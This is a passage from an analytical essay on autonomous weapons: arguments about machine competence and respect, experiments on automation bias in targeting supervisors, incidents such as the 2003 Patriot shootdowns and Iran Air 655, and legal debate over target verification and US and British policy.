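The example shows that a weapon with poor judgement can sometimes be the less harmful choice. But it assumes that people have already identified the building as a lawful target and that the commander has a reliable forecast of the drone's mistakes inside it. An army that sent the same drone over a village would have neither, and error rates from one place can be badly wrong in another. Wood is also too confident about some of the easy cases. He writes that missile-defence systems target objects that can "by definition, only be hostile", but in 2003 a Patriot system classified a friendly Tornado jet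 as one of those objects.

Wood corrects Sparrow's earlier argument about reading intentions to surrender. The law protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, so attackers do not have to discover hidden intentions, although fighters whose signals are unclear remain a problem.

Wood argues that an attacker's duty to the wounded depends on what the attacker can see. A pilot firing on a trench from a fast aircraft cannot see who is unconscious, and the law does not require the pilot to do so. This seems to give attackers a lighter duty when their weapons have worse sensors, which would oddly reward using such weapons. The requirement to choose a less harmful weapon when feasible reduces this problem but may not remove it.

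Wood suggests that, in wars where fighters wear no uniform, weapons could treat everyone as a civilian until they commit a hostile act, such as aiming a gun at soldiers. That rule would spare the farmer guarding sheep, but Wood accepts that it would also spare many lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone. A weapon following the rule could still kill a villager who shoots at soldiers to stop them looting, even though the law protects that villager.

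Sparrow agrees with Wood that narrow tasks make the problem easier. In *Robots and respect* he accepts that machines might distinguish targets more reliably than people when attacking ships, aircraft or tanks within a limited area. But he and Wood disagree about mistakes. Sparrow points out that soldiers who negligently killed two civilians for every ten combatants could not excuse themselves by saying that others usually kill three. By the same reasoning, making fewer mistakes than soldiers would not be enough to justify using a machine. This standard is convincing for negligence, but no army can promise to avoid every honest mistake, with or without machines. It is harder to say how many foreseeable mistakes would make using the weapon negligent.

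Wood's argument implies that an army can sometimes lawfully use an incompetent weapon, because the commander has made the difficult judgement beforehand. It does not refute the claim that software lacks competence.

### Would it be wrong even if the machine judged well?

Sparrow's deeper objection would apply even to a machine that attacked only lawful targets. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that we owe respect even to people we are trying to kill, so whatever we do to them must respond to them as persons. On this view, a soldier who considers whether someone is a combatant acknowledges that this person might have a right not to be attacked. When a machine selects the target, nobody considers that question about the person, and the relationship that respect requires is missing.

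One reply is that the machine is only a means by which people kill. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know who will die there, and a soldier who lays a mine does not know whether anyone will step on it. If respect is possible in those cases, it should also be possible when an officer launches an autonomous weapon. Sparrow largely accepts this reply for machines that are not agents, though he notes that many people are uneasy about mines and long-range killing too.

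Sparrow then offers a weaker version of the argument, based on what the choice of weapon expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead person no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Sparrow argues that sending a robot to kill people treats them "like vermin". What counts as disrespect depends partly on social convention, and he admits that this makes the case against the weapons weaker than many critics would like. He still considers it strong enough to justify a treaty banning them. The argument has little force against a gun that shoots down shells, because its targets are not people.

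Sparrow's evidence for the convention is a survey that found widespread hostility to letting robots kill people. But people might be hostile because they expect robots to kill the wrong people, in which case better software could change their minds. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, tries to isolate opposition based on principle. It asked people whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. Someone worried only about mistakes could agree with all three statements. The study notes that questions would need to vary the expected harm to civilians to measure opposition that depends on results. The most useful question for Sparrow's argument would be whether people still object when the machine would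 kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would.

Better AI could even strengthen the first version of the argument from respect. A mine is easier to think of as its owner's tool than a weapon whose software weighs civilian deaths against military advantage and gives reasons for its choice. Sparrow pointed out in 2016 that the more advocates praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that the weapon merely carries out an officer's intention. If engineers overcame Sharkey's doubts about competence, they might therefore make Sparrow's objection harder to answer.

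## Do human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

Supervisors catch some of the machine's mistakes, and how many depends mainly on whether they have their own evidence to check its suggestions against. In experiments, army cadets who could compare a picture with a guide resisted roughly nine in ten wrong suggestions, while people relying on a brief glimpse resisted as few as three in ten. Nobody has published such a figure for a weapon in use. In the best-known accidents, supervisors accepted a wrong classification or misread correct data.

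### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey's levels of control simplify a ten-step scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. That scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. Sharkey judged each of his own levels at the ICRC's 2014 meeting and again in the 2018 *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*.

| Level | Who does what | Verdict in 2014 | Verdict in 2018 |
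|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable in suitable conditions | The ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable in suitable conditions | Possibly acceptable, if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Possibly acceptable, given enough time | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
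| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks alone | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

At level 1, the commander understands the target area at the moment of attack and can react to anything that has changed since planning. The commander has time to think about what the target is, why it matters and whom the strike might harm, and can quickly call it off. This standard is demanding even for ordinary weapons, since an artillery officer who fires at map coordinates on an observer's word does not have full awareness of the target area.

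Level 2 still leaves the choice to a person, but Sharkey warned that people in a hurry tend to take whatever the software ranks first. At level 3 there is only one suggestion, and the easiest response is to accept it. At level 4 the attack also goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing, so a distracted supervisor allows an attack that level 3 would have prevented. Sharkey objected that this undermines the legal presumption that people are civilians when there is doubt. Level 5 is an autonomous weapon with no supervisor.

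Sharkey's change of mind about level 3 matters most, because many people take keeping a human "in the loop" to mean that a human approves each target. In 2014 Sharkey thought level 3 might be acceptable if the human had enough time to deliberate. The 2018 paper no longer makes that exception, but this stricter view did not rest on new evidence, since the experiment it cites, by the engineer Mary Cummings, had been published by 2006.

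### Four weaknesses of fast thinking

Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking, which people use to ride a bicycle, from the slow, deliberate kind they need for a diplomatic decision. Deliberate thinking takes attention and memory, so stress and hurry disrupt it. Automatic thinking starts first, and people have to make an effort to override it. Sharkey, drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, lists four ways in which it can mislead a weapon's supervisor:

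- **It suppresses doubt.** If something looks as though it might be a target, fast thinking settles on "target" without searching for other explanations.
- **It invents causes and intentions.** Someone who sees people loading muckrakes, a farm tool, onto a lorry may build a story in which they are loading rifles.
- **It believes and confirms.** People accept a suggestion and then notice the evidence that fits it. When the suggestion comes from a computer, this is automation bias.
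- **It ignores missing evidence.** The man shooting at a wolf looks hostile to anyone who does not ask what lies outside the picture.

People have these weaknesses even without a computer's advice. The helicopter crew in Baghdad who mistook a camera lens for a rocket launcher had no software recommending a target. Level 1 therefore reduces only the errors caused by the machine's suggestions, unless the extra time also makes people think more carefully.

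People also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, when they reject a computer's advice even though it is better than their own judgement. Experiments can test whether supervisors accept too much of the machine's advice or too little.

### The Tomahawk experiment

The study that Sharkey cites against level 3 concerned Tomahawk cruise missiles and appears to be the one Cummings and Guerlain describe in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*. The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk that operators could redirect in flight, and expected to launch up to 128 missiles in a single strike. If a new target appeared, an operator would have to decide quickly which missile to send.

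Sixty-four engineering students took part after an hour and a half of training and a quiz, which six others failed. Each student worked from a printed table of missiles and targets and circled the best missile for the new target. They did this once with the table alone and once with symbols that ranked three candidates by how well they suited the task. For half the students, the top recommendation was wrong because the computer's calculation left out a piece of intelligence that the students had.

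The symbols made students faster but not more accurate overall. Students gave significantly fewer right answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. That fits automation bias, but the test did not compare students who had a wrong recommendation with students who faced the same problem without one. The extra intelligence may have made the problem harder.

This is weak evidence for a general conclusion about level 3, because the students chose between missiles and never judged whether a target was lawful. They also picked from a ranked list, which is level 2 on Sharkey's own scale.

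Cummings and Guerlain drew a more modest conclusion. In the next prototype, the computer would work out which missiles could reach the target in time but would not recommend one. They also cite an experiment in which pilots had to deal with ice on an aircraft. Pilots who received a computer's advice did better than unaided pilots when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong.

### Simulated drone strikes

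Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested people on a task closer to targeting. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that a mistake could kill children. The robot said it could make mistakes, but participants did not know that its opinions were random.

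In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, with 423 people online, they changed their answer in 67.3% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

These figures give a rough estimate of how often people kept a right answer when the robot disagreed. If the robot disagreed equally often with right and wrong answers, then about 72 of every 100 answers it disagreed with in the first experiment were right. People changed 58 of the 100, and the number of right answers fell by 18, so they must have dropped about 38 right answers and corrected about 20 wrong ones. They kept 34 of the 72 right answers, or 47%. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 30%.

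Changing an answer was sometimes reasonable. Participants who changed their answers had been about 50% confident in them, compared with about 66% for those who kept theirs. In the second experiment, those who changed also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is right 70% of the time should usually defer to an adviser who is right 90% of the time. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was good, which they couldn't check because they never learned which answers were right.

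A humanlike appearance made little difference. Participants deferred to a talking humanoid on a screen in 67.9% of disagreements and to a plain machine with a text box in 65.1%. Holbrook and colleagues note that the task does not resemble real military procedures and that they did not test soldiers. The results are most relevant to a supervisor who sees the target only briefly and seldom learns whether the last strike was right.

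### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants looked at pictures of the aircraft for up to ten seconds and judged by the shape of the wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from an adviser described as either an AI system or a human analyst. They changed their answer after 23% of recommendations.

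That figure counts every change, including changes from wrong to right, so it does not measure how many errors people caught. Participants also had good reason to want help, because they got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice rounds right without time pressure, and guessing would have averaged 2.5.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make supervisors more trusting without making them better at spotting mistakes, though the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

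### Cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's answer in 8.3% of the trials in which it was wrong, and the civilians did so in 18.2%. Both figures are adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

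The other 91.7% of cases include some in which the cadets had already given a wrong answer and the AI gave the same one, so the cadets did not catch the AI's mistake in all of them. Cadets scored 77% in practice and civilians 52%. If each group did as well in the test as in practice, cadets gave up about 11% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, and civilians about 35%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably misleading. The calculation uses 516 cadet trials, which is about the total number of easier trials with AI advice, so it seems to include trials in which cadets already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

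The cadets' advantage may come from military training, from teaching about AI or from being better at the task. The civilians also took the survey three years earlier, in 2022. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training was the cause. Ten short rounds in a classroom survey are weak evidence of how people perform at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

The largest military experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system and found no automation bias. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm. Shereshevsky (2026), a researcher on what appears to be the same study, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing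 to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically do what a computer suggests, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes, because the reported result concerns how willing they are to approve suggestions. Suppose half of a system's suggested targets are wrong and a supervisor rejects 40% of all suggestions at random. The supervisor looks sceptical, but half of the approved targets will still be wrong. To measure skill, researchers would need to compare how often people approve right and wrong suggestions.

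Soldiers' own accounts have the same limitation, because people do not usually notice their own automation bias. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advisers on military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a robot could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly.

Automated help can also fail to improve results even when people use it sensibly. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants searched for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their detection or classification when they were alert. When they were tired, their performance with it did not decline, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

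### Do training, explanations, time or warnings help?

The evidence on whether training reduces automation bias is mixed. The West Point result is encouraging, but *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) cites conflicting studies. In one experiment it describes, 39 of 40 people followed a computer's wrong instructions at least once, although they could have checked them against the instruments. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that a badly designed interface can cause automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

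When the researchers gave the Israeli participants more detail about the information behind a recommendation, the gap in trust between the human officers and the software disappeared. The abstract says that these explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation. But closing the gap meant that participants became relatively more willing to approve the software's suggestions, which helps only if the suggestions are right. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

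**Time** probably helps supervisors catch mistakes, though nobody has tested this properly on targeting decisions. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people matched faces less accurately when they had to hurry, and that a facial recognition system helped them most under those conditions. They also tended to follow the system when it was wrong. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice, but those rounds shortened the time and hid more of the aircraft, so the difference may not be due to time pressure alone. Extra time is unlikely to help a supervisor who has only the machine's output to look at.

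**Showing uncertainty** has a modest effect, which can help or harm. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust. But the advice was equally unreliable in both cases, so the reassuring description made cadets almost twice as likely to change their minds for no good reason. An honest description of the adviser would have helped them, but one exaggerated by its manufacturer would have done harm.

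Knowing a system's accuracy is not always enough to use it well, either. The people in the face-matching experiment knew the system's true accuracy, but they overruled some of its correct answers, accepted some of its errors, and never did as well as the system alone. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports the same pattern and finds that people who trusted the system more gained more from it. We should expect this when the software is better than the person, as it often is at matching strangers' faces. More trust may not help when the software is weak or the question is one of law.

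Two other measures look promising. Cummings describes a flight-simulator experiment in which people who had to justify their decisions followed wrong advice less often and missed fewer of the problems that the computer did not report. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set period before they see the AI's recommendation, which reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. That would move a level 3 system closer to level 1 but make it slower.

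Adding a second supervisor may help less than it seems. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* compares flight crews that received automated cues with crews that used a paper checklist. When a cue was wrong, the crews that received it made the resulting mistake more often than the checklist crews did, and they talked to each other less before acting.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

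The Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. The F/A-18's pilot died. Sharkey and Cummings both date these incidents to 2004, but Horowitz and Kahn correctly give 2003.

The British defence ministry's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, which the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the system to reclassify it. The crew also had a poorer picture of the airspace than they should have had, because some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

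In the second case, US Central Command found that the Patriot system had mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi ballistic missile. Cummings, citing a US Army report on the war, writes that operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, that displays were confusing and often wrong, and that they lacked training in such a complex system. The British inquiry's figure of one minute may differ from the ten seconds because the two describe different stages or modes of operation.

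Sharkey uses both shootdowns to illustrate level 4, the short veto. But according to the British inquiry, the missile crew decided to launch, which is closer to level 3. The Tornado shootdown is therefore better evidence for Sharkey's later view that approval alone is not enough. The crew approved a wrong label, and their only other evidence, the lack of a reply from the jet's transponder, was consistent with it.

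The operators acted as they had been trained to, and Horowitz and Kahn describe an established practice of defaulting to automated settings, so automation bias in individuals is not a sufficient explanation. In 2005 a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to support it. Neither inquiry reported how many other false tracks Patriot crews recognised and did not fire on, so an error rate cannot be calculated from the two accidents.

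### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's equipment had recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian code, but the crew believed it was a fighter descending towards them.

Cummings blames the display. The software and hardware worked as designed, but the display showed the aircraft's altitude without showing how fast it was changing. Operators needed to know whether the aircraft was climbing, so they had to compare readings from different times and do the subtraction in their heads or on paper during a battle.

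Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, writing that the ship's system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. This overstates how clear the output was. According to Cummings, the crew misread correct numbers rather than disbelieving them.

At the 2014 meeting, Ronald Arkin used the same disaster to argue for autonomous weapons. People under stress can fit new information into a story they already believe, which he called "scenario fulfilment", and he argued that robots need not share this weakness. A computer would certainly have subtracted the altitudes correctly, but the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as a missile despite correct arithmetic. Iran Air 655 therefore supports having computers do the arithmetic much more strongly than it supports letting them decide what the result means.

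### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. According to the report, the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

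The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal and military requirements.

Researchers disagree about whether analysts approved targets within seconds. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, repeats reports of approvals in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues cite a later Washington Post investigation and write that such early reports were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. The two explanations overlap, since commanders who accept a known error rate have less reason to make analysts check each name. No public records show how long analysts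 usually spent on each name or how many they rejected.

If the officers' account is right, the check could not have caught most of the errors that mattered. Confirming that a target was a man would remove a woman the system had listed by mistake, but not a male civilian. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. In 20 seconds, even an analyst with no automation bias would have had little chance of finding evidence that a man was not a fighter.

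Pressure from commanders for more targets, which participants in an experiment do not face, may explain why Israeli personnel distrusted an algorithm in an experiment while officers in the war reported approving algorithmic suggestions within seconds. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that the problem lies in institutions that value speed and volume over deliberation, which interface design would not fix. It also argues that AI can narrow the options before a commander knows there was a choice.

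Shereshevsky illustrates the change in volume with a traditional team that identifies a hundred targets a year and an AI system that produces fifty a day. Two analysts working eight hours each could spend about 19 minutes on each of the day's targets. To allow more time per target, commanders have to employ more analysts or attack fewer targets, and attacking fewer gives up much of the reason for buying the system.

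### Is an unreliable supervisor better than none?

Sharkey argued in 2014 that a person in control can notice when a system is behaving strangely and step in. Removing supervisors because they sometimes fail would remove that check. The experiments support this argument, since even the people who did worst rejected some wrong suggestions. The table applies the experiments' estimates to 1,000 suggested targets, of which 100 are wrong.

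| Who the supervisors were | What they could check | Wrong suggestions caught | Wrong suggestions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | – | 0% | 100 |
| Online participants | Memory of a brief image | about 30% | 70 |
| Participants in the laboratory | Memory of a brief image | about 47% | 53 |
| Young civilians | A picture and a guide | about 65% | 35 |
| West Point cadets | A picture and a guide | about 89% | 11 |

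These percentages come from different tasks and rest on rough estimates, so they show a range and do not predict what would happen with a weapon. They are probably too high for hurried approval at level 3, because people in all of these experiments made their own judgement before they saw the advice, while a level 3 supervisor may first see the target with the software's label already on it. They could be too low for a team with several hours and several sources of information, although the whole team can still be wrong, as in Kabul in 2021.

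When a supervisor can only approve or block the software's suggestions, blocking one cannot create a new wrongful attack. The drawbacks are delay and missed targets, which can be serious when the target is an incoming missile. The crew of the Vincennes had more power, because they could decide for themselves that an aircraft was hostile.

The advantage disappears if commands use the supervisor as a reason to attack more. In the table, supervisors who catch 47% of errors reduce the number of wrong approvals from 100 to 53. If the army triples the number of suggestions because it has supervisors, and the share of errors stays the same, they will approve about 159 wrong ones, more than the 100 the original system would have produced without a supervisor.

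The software can also fail to mark something, such as a family near the target. The supervisor then has no wrong suggestion to reject and has to notice the family without prompting. Kahn and colleagues could not test for mistakes of this kind, because their participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

People may be more useful for spotting a pattern of errors than for judging each case. When the launcher detector reports 900 farm lorries as missile launchers in a region with only 20 real ones, a supervisor who looks at one blurred lorry at a time might approve many of them. But one who sees the total and knows roughly how many launchers the enemy owns could tell at once, without identifying any of the lorries, that the software had failed, and switch it off.

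## What control is left when no one approves each target?

People can still decide in advance what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how often, and they can keep a way to stop it. These limits reduce the possible strikes to a set small enough for a commander to consider each one before launch. Lawyers disagree about whether this is enough to meet the legal duty to verify a target, and governments have not agreed on whether to make the limits binding.

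### Limits set before launch

The ICRC wants to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. The limits would cover the type of target, the area, the duration, the number of strikes and the presence of civilians. A person would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Each limit makes up for something recognition software does badly.

Limiting targets to objects such as tanks, missile batteries and warships makes up for the software's inability to identify what people are using an object for. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to target utility trucks borrowed by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

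A smaller search area contains fewer things to mistake for a target. The launcher detector described earlier finds 95% of missile launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for them. Suppose four launchers are hiding within 5 kilometres of a village, in countryside with two other vehicles per square kilometre. If the weapon searches only within those 5 kilometres, it will report 3.8 launchers and 1.6 other vehicles on average, so about 71% of its reports will be right. If it searches everywhere within 50 kilometres of the village, and there are no more launchers in that larger area, it will report about 157 other vehicles, and only about 2% of its reports will be right.

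A time limit keeps the commander's knowledge from going out of date. Suppose a commander has checked that a road is clear of civilians, and civilian vehicles arrive at random, one every two hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/2). That is 8% for a weapon that searches for ten minutes and 99% for one that searches for nine hours, as the Harpy can. "Vehicle on this road" may be an adequate target profile for the first weapon but not for the second.

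A cap on strikes reduces the damage when mistakes come in clusters. In the region where farmers drive a lorry that looks like a launcher, the detector would report some 900 lorries as launchers. A group of drones with a cap of three strikes could destroy at most three of them before somebody had to decide whether to allow more. The cap does not make any single strike more likely to be right, so it helps only if that person examines the results before allowing more. A Harpy has a built-in cap of one, since it destroys itself in the attack.

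If the weapon is used only where no civilians or civilian objects are near any possible target, the attackers don't have to judge proportionality, because there is no expected civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage. But somebody has to establish that none are there, and in a city this limit would rule out nearly every use.

An operator can stop a weapon when circumstances change unexpectedly, but only if the link works and the operator notices the change in time. The drones that Ukrainian officials described after the Zaporizhzhia strike had no antennas, so nobody could have called them back. For weapons that users cannot stop, the ICRC wants a mechanism that destroys or neutralises them, and a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their purpose. It warns that these devices alone do not satisfy the duty to take precautions. If a weapon strikes too fast for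 anyone to intervene, and a slower one would achieve the same goal with less harm to civilians, the law may require the commander to use the slower one.

Some of these limits are more than a century old. In 1907 states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. A 1996 protocol on landmines added rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines stay active. Most states soon decided these rules were too weak for anti-personnel mines, which led to the ban of 1997. An ordinary mine can outlast the war it was meant for, so it is the extreme case of a weapon without a time limit. The history of mines is therefore weak evidence against limits that armies enforce, but it gives good reason to doubt that armies will always enforce them.

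### What verifying a target involves

Target verification is the legal duty to do everything feasible to check that what is about to be attacked may be attacked. Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides it into four parts:

1. gathering information about the possible target and the situation around it;
2. assessing how reliable that information is;
3. characterising the target in law, which means deciding whether it is a military objective that no other rule protects;
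4. tying that finding to the actual object, by confirming that the thing about to be hit is the thing that passed the first three checks.

In a planned air strike, different people do these jobs at different times. Intelligence staff compile a folder on a building, and others test the sources. Headquarters then decides, with legal advice, that the building is a military objective. That decision may come days or weeks before the attack, and it is based on the folder's description of the building. Just before the strike, the crew must confirm that the building in front of them is the one in the folder and is still a valid target. Sari argues that the attackers have not fully met the duty until that last step is done.

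This depends on reading the duty as applying to particular objects, not categories. Deciding that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the shape on the screen is a launcher or a lorry. Sari finds support in the treaty's wording, which refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and in military manuals. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, for example, a target's place on an approved list is not sufficient verification, because the intelligence has to be current when the attack takes place. Sari also cites *Dragomir Milošević*, a war crimes case about attacks on Sarajevo, in which the appeal judges refused to infer that attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place.

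States also differ on how sure attackers must be. Norway's manual requires that the target is more likely lawful than not, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires an honest belief that rests on more than speculation. Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, because the certainty required should depend on what the attack would achieve and how much harm a mistake would do. This is a problem for designers, who must give the software a threshold before launch, because a single setting cannot suit both a radar in an empty desert and one beside a hospital unless the weapon can distinguish the two situations.

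### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari applies the four parts to two Israeli weapons. The Harpy matches radar pulses to a stored library. The SPICE-250, a guided munition made by Rafael, compares its camera's view with target types its software learned before the strike.

Pilots normally assign each SPICE-250 a specific target before release, so in that use it is not an autonomous weapon. According to Rafael, its customers' policies and rules of engagement determine whether the munition may attack another target if it cannot find the assigned one. In 2019, the company described automatic selection of a second target as a possible future addition. Sari therefore considers a hypothetical use, in which an army sends such a weapon to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown.

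| Part of verification | Harpy | Weapon like the SPICE-250, searching an area |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People choose the area and supply the library; the weapon detects radar signals | People choose the area and the target types; the weapon's camera finds objects |
| Assessing reliability | People set how close a match must be; the weapon measures the match | The same, but the weapon compares the object with learned features |
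| Characterising in law | People do this for the whole category before launch | People do this for each category before launch |
| Tying the finding to the actual object | The weapon does this when it matches a signal and dives | The weapon does this, and also ranks the candidates and tracks the one it has chosen |

In both cases people make the legal decision about the category, and the weapon classifies a particular object as belonging to it. The second weapon takes over more of the work. Its learned features are only a proxy for the legal category, so it may respond to something that merely appeared alongside guns in its training pictures, such as the ground they stood on. It also has to follow the chosen target until impact. If a gun drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side, the weapon must not treat the tractor as the gun.

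A third difference would arise if the software kept learning during the mission. It could change which features count as "gun", altering the category that people had approved. Rafael describes learning that happens before the strike, which avoids this problem as long as somebody tests the result before launch.

Sari argues that other duties also cannot be met until the weapon selects a target. Nobody can forecast the civilian harm from a strike without knowing where the target is and what surrounds it, so attackers cannot complete the proportionality assessment at launch. An army could comply by having the weapon send its sensor data to a person to assess, though this would slow the attack. It could leave the assessment to the software, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI is not capable of it. Recent language models have weakened that consensus a little, but the best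 of them are far too large for a small munition to carry. Engineers could also program the weapon to abort the attack whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects nearby. This is the easiest task for the software, but it greatly reduces what the weapon can attack, and it would not work for a Harpy, whose receiver cannot detect civilians.

### Can a commander verify a target that the weapon has not chosen yet?

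The ICRC thinks that commanders must assess every possible strike before they activate an autonomous weapon. It holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and that only people may judge whether an attack is lawful. This assessment must also allow for any changes the commanders can reasonably foresee. If they cannot assess the strikes this way, they must narrow the mission or not launch.

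Sari answers that there is no particular object to assess at activation. If the duty concerns particular objects, nobody can complete it then, and the weapon has to perform the last part itself. Anyone who holds that a machine may never make a legal assessment would therefore have to conclude that every autonomous weapon is unlawful. Some lawyers accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it wants to allow many of these weapons, with restrictions.

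Sari would drop the rule against delegation. The treaty places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" but does not specify which tools they may use to fulfil it. People would still have to verify the target whenever this was feasible and they could do it with more confidence than the machine. Sari would allow an army to delegate all four parts to the weapon where involving people would destroy the military advantage, provided the weapon was reliable enough and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm.

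The ICRC's position is stronger than it appears from this argument, because a commander can sometimes check every possible target without knowing which one the weapon will strike. If good evidence shows that every warship in a closed stretch of sea belongs to the enemy, any warship the weapon hits there will be an enemy warship. But the commander cannot check in advance whether one of the crews will surrender an hour later. Sari is right about such changes, and the ICRC partly agrees. It accepts that instructions issued before an attack are not enough precaution on their own, and it wants users to be able to stop the weapon.

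With today's weapons, the two positions would often lead to the same decision. Sari's test depends on how well the machine verifies targets, and public tests show that recognition can fail badly on unfamiliar terrain or from new angles. An army that applied Sari's test seriously would limit its weapons to places and targets much like those the ICRC would allow. The disagreement will matter more if recognition becomes reliable in unfamiliar places. Sari could then accept a search over a wide area in which no person had assessed every possible strike, but the ICRC could not.

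Sari is less convincing on the rule on doubt. Sari thinks a weapon applies the rule if it holds its fire whenever its confidence in a match falls below a suitable level. That can work when the target is a missile battery's guidance radar, but not when it is an "adult with rifle", because the doubt is then about the person's status rather than the match.

### What the United States, Britain and the ICRC would require

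American policy does not require a person to approve each target. The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which Sari still cited in August 2026, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It does set limits in advance. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions.

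The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. The main safeguard is therefore an internal review that the department can relax without outside approval.

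Britain has also accepted that humans can exercise control in advance. The defence ministry's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean either real-time supervision or limits on how the system operates. Four years earlier, as Sari recounts, British diplomats had argued that the Phalanx gun can detect targets within parameters set by its controller but cannot select them by its own reasoning. On that view, many weapons that the ICRC wants to regulate would not count as autonomous.

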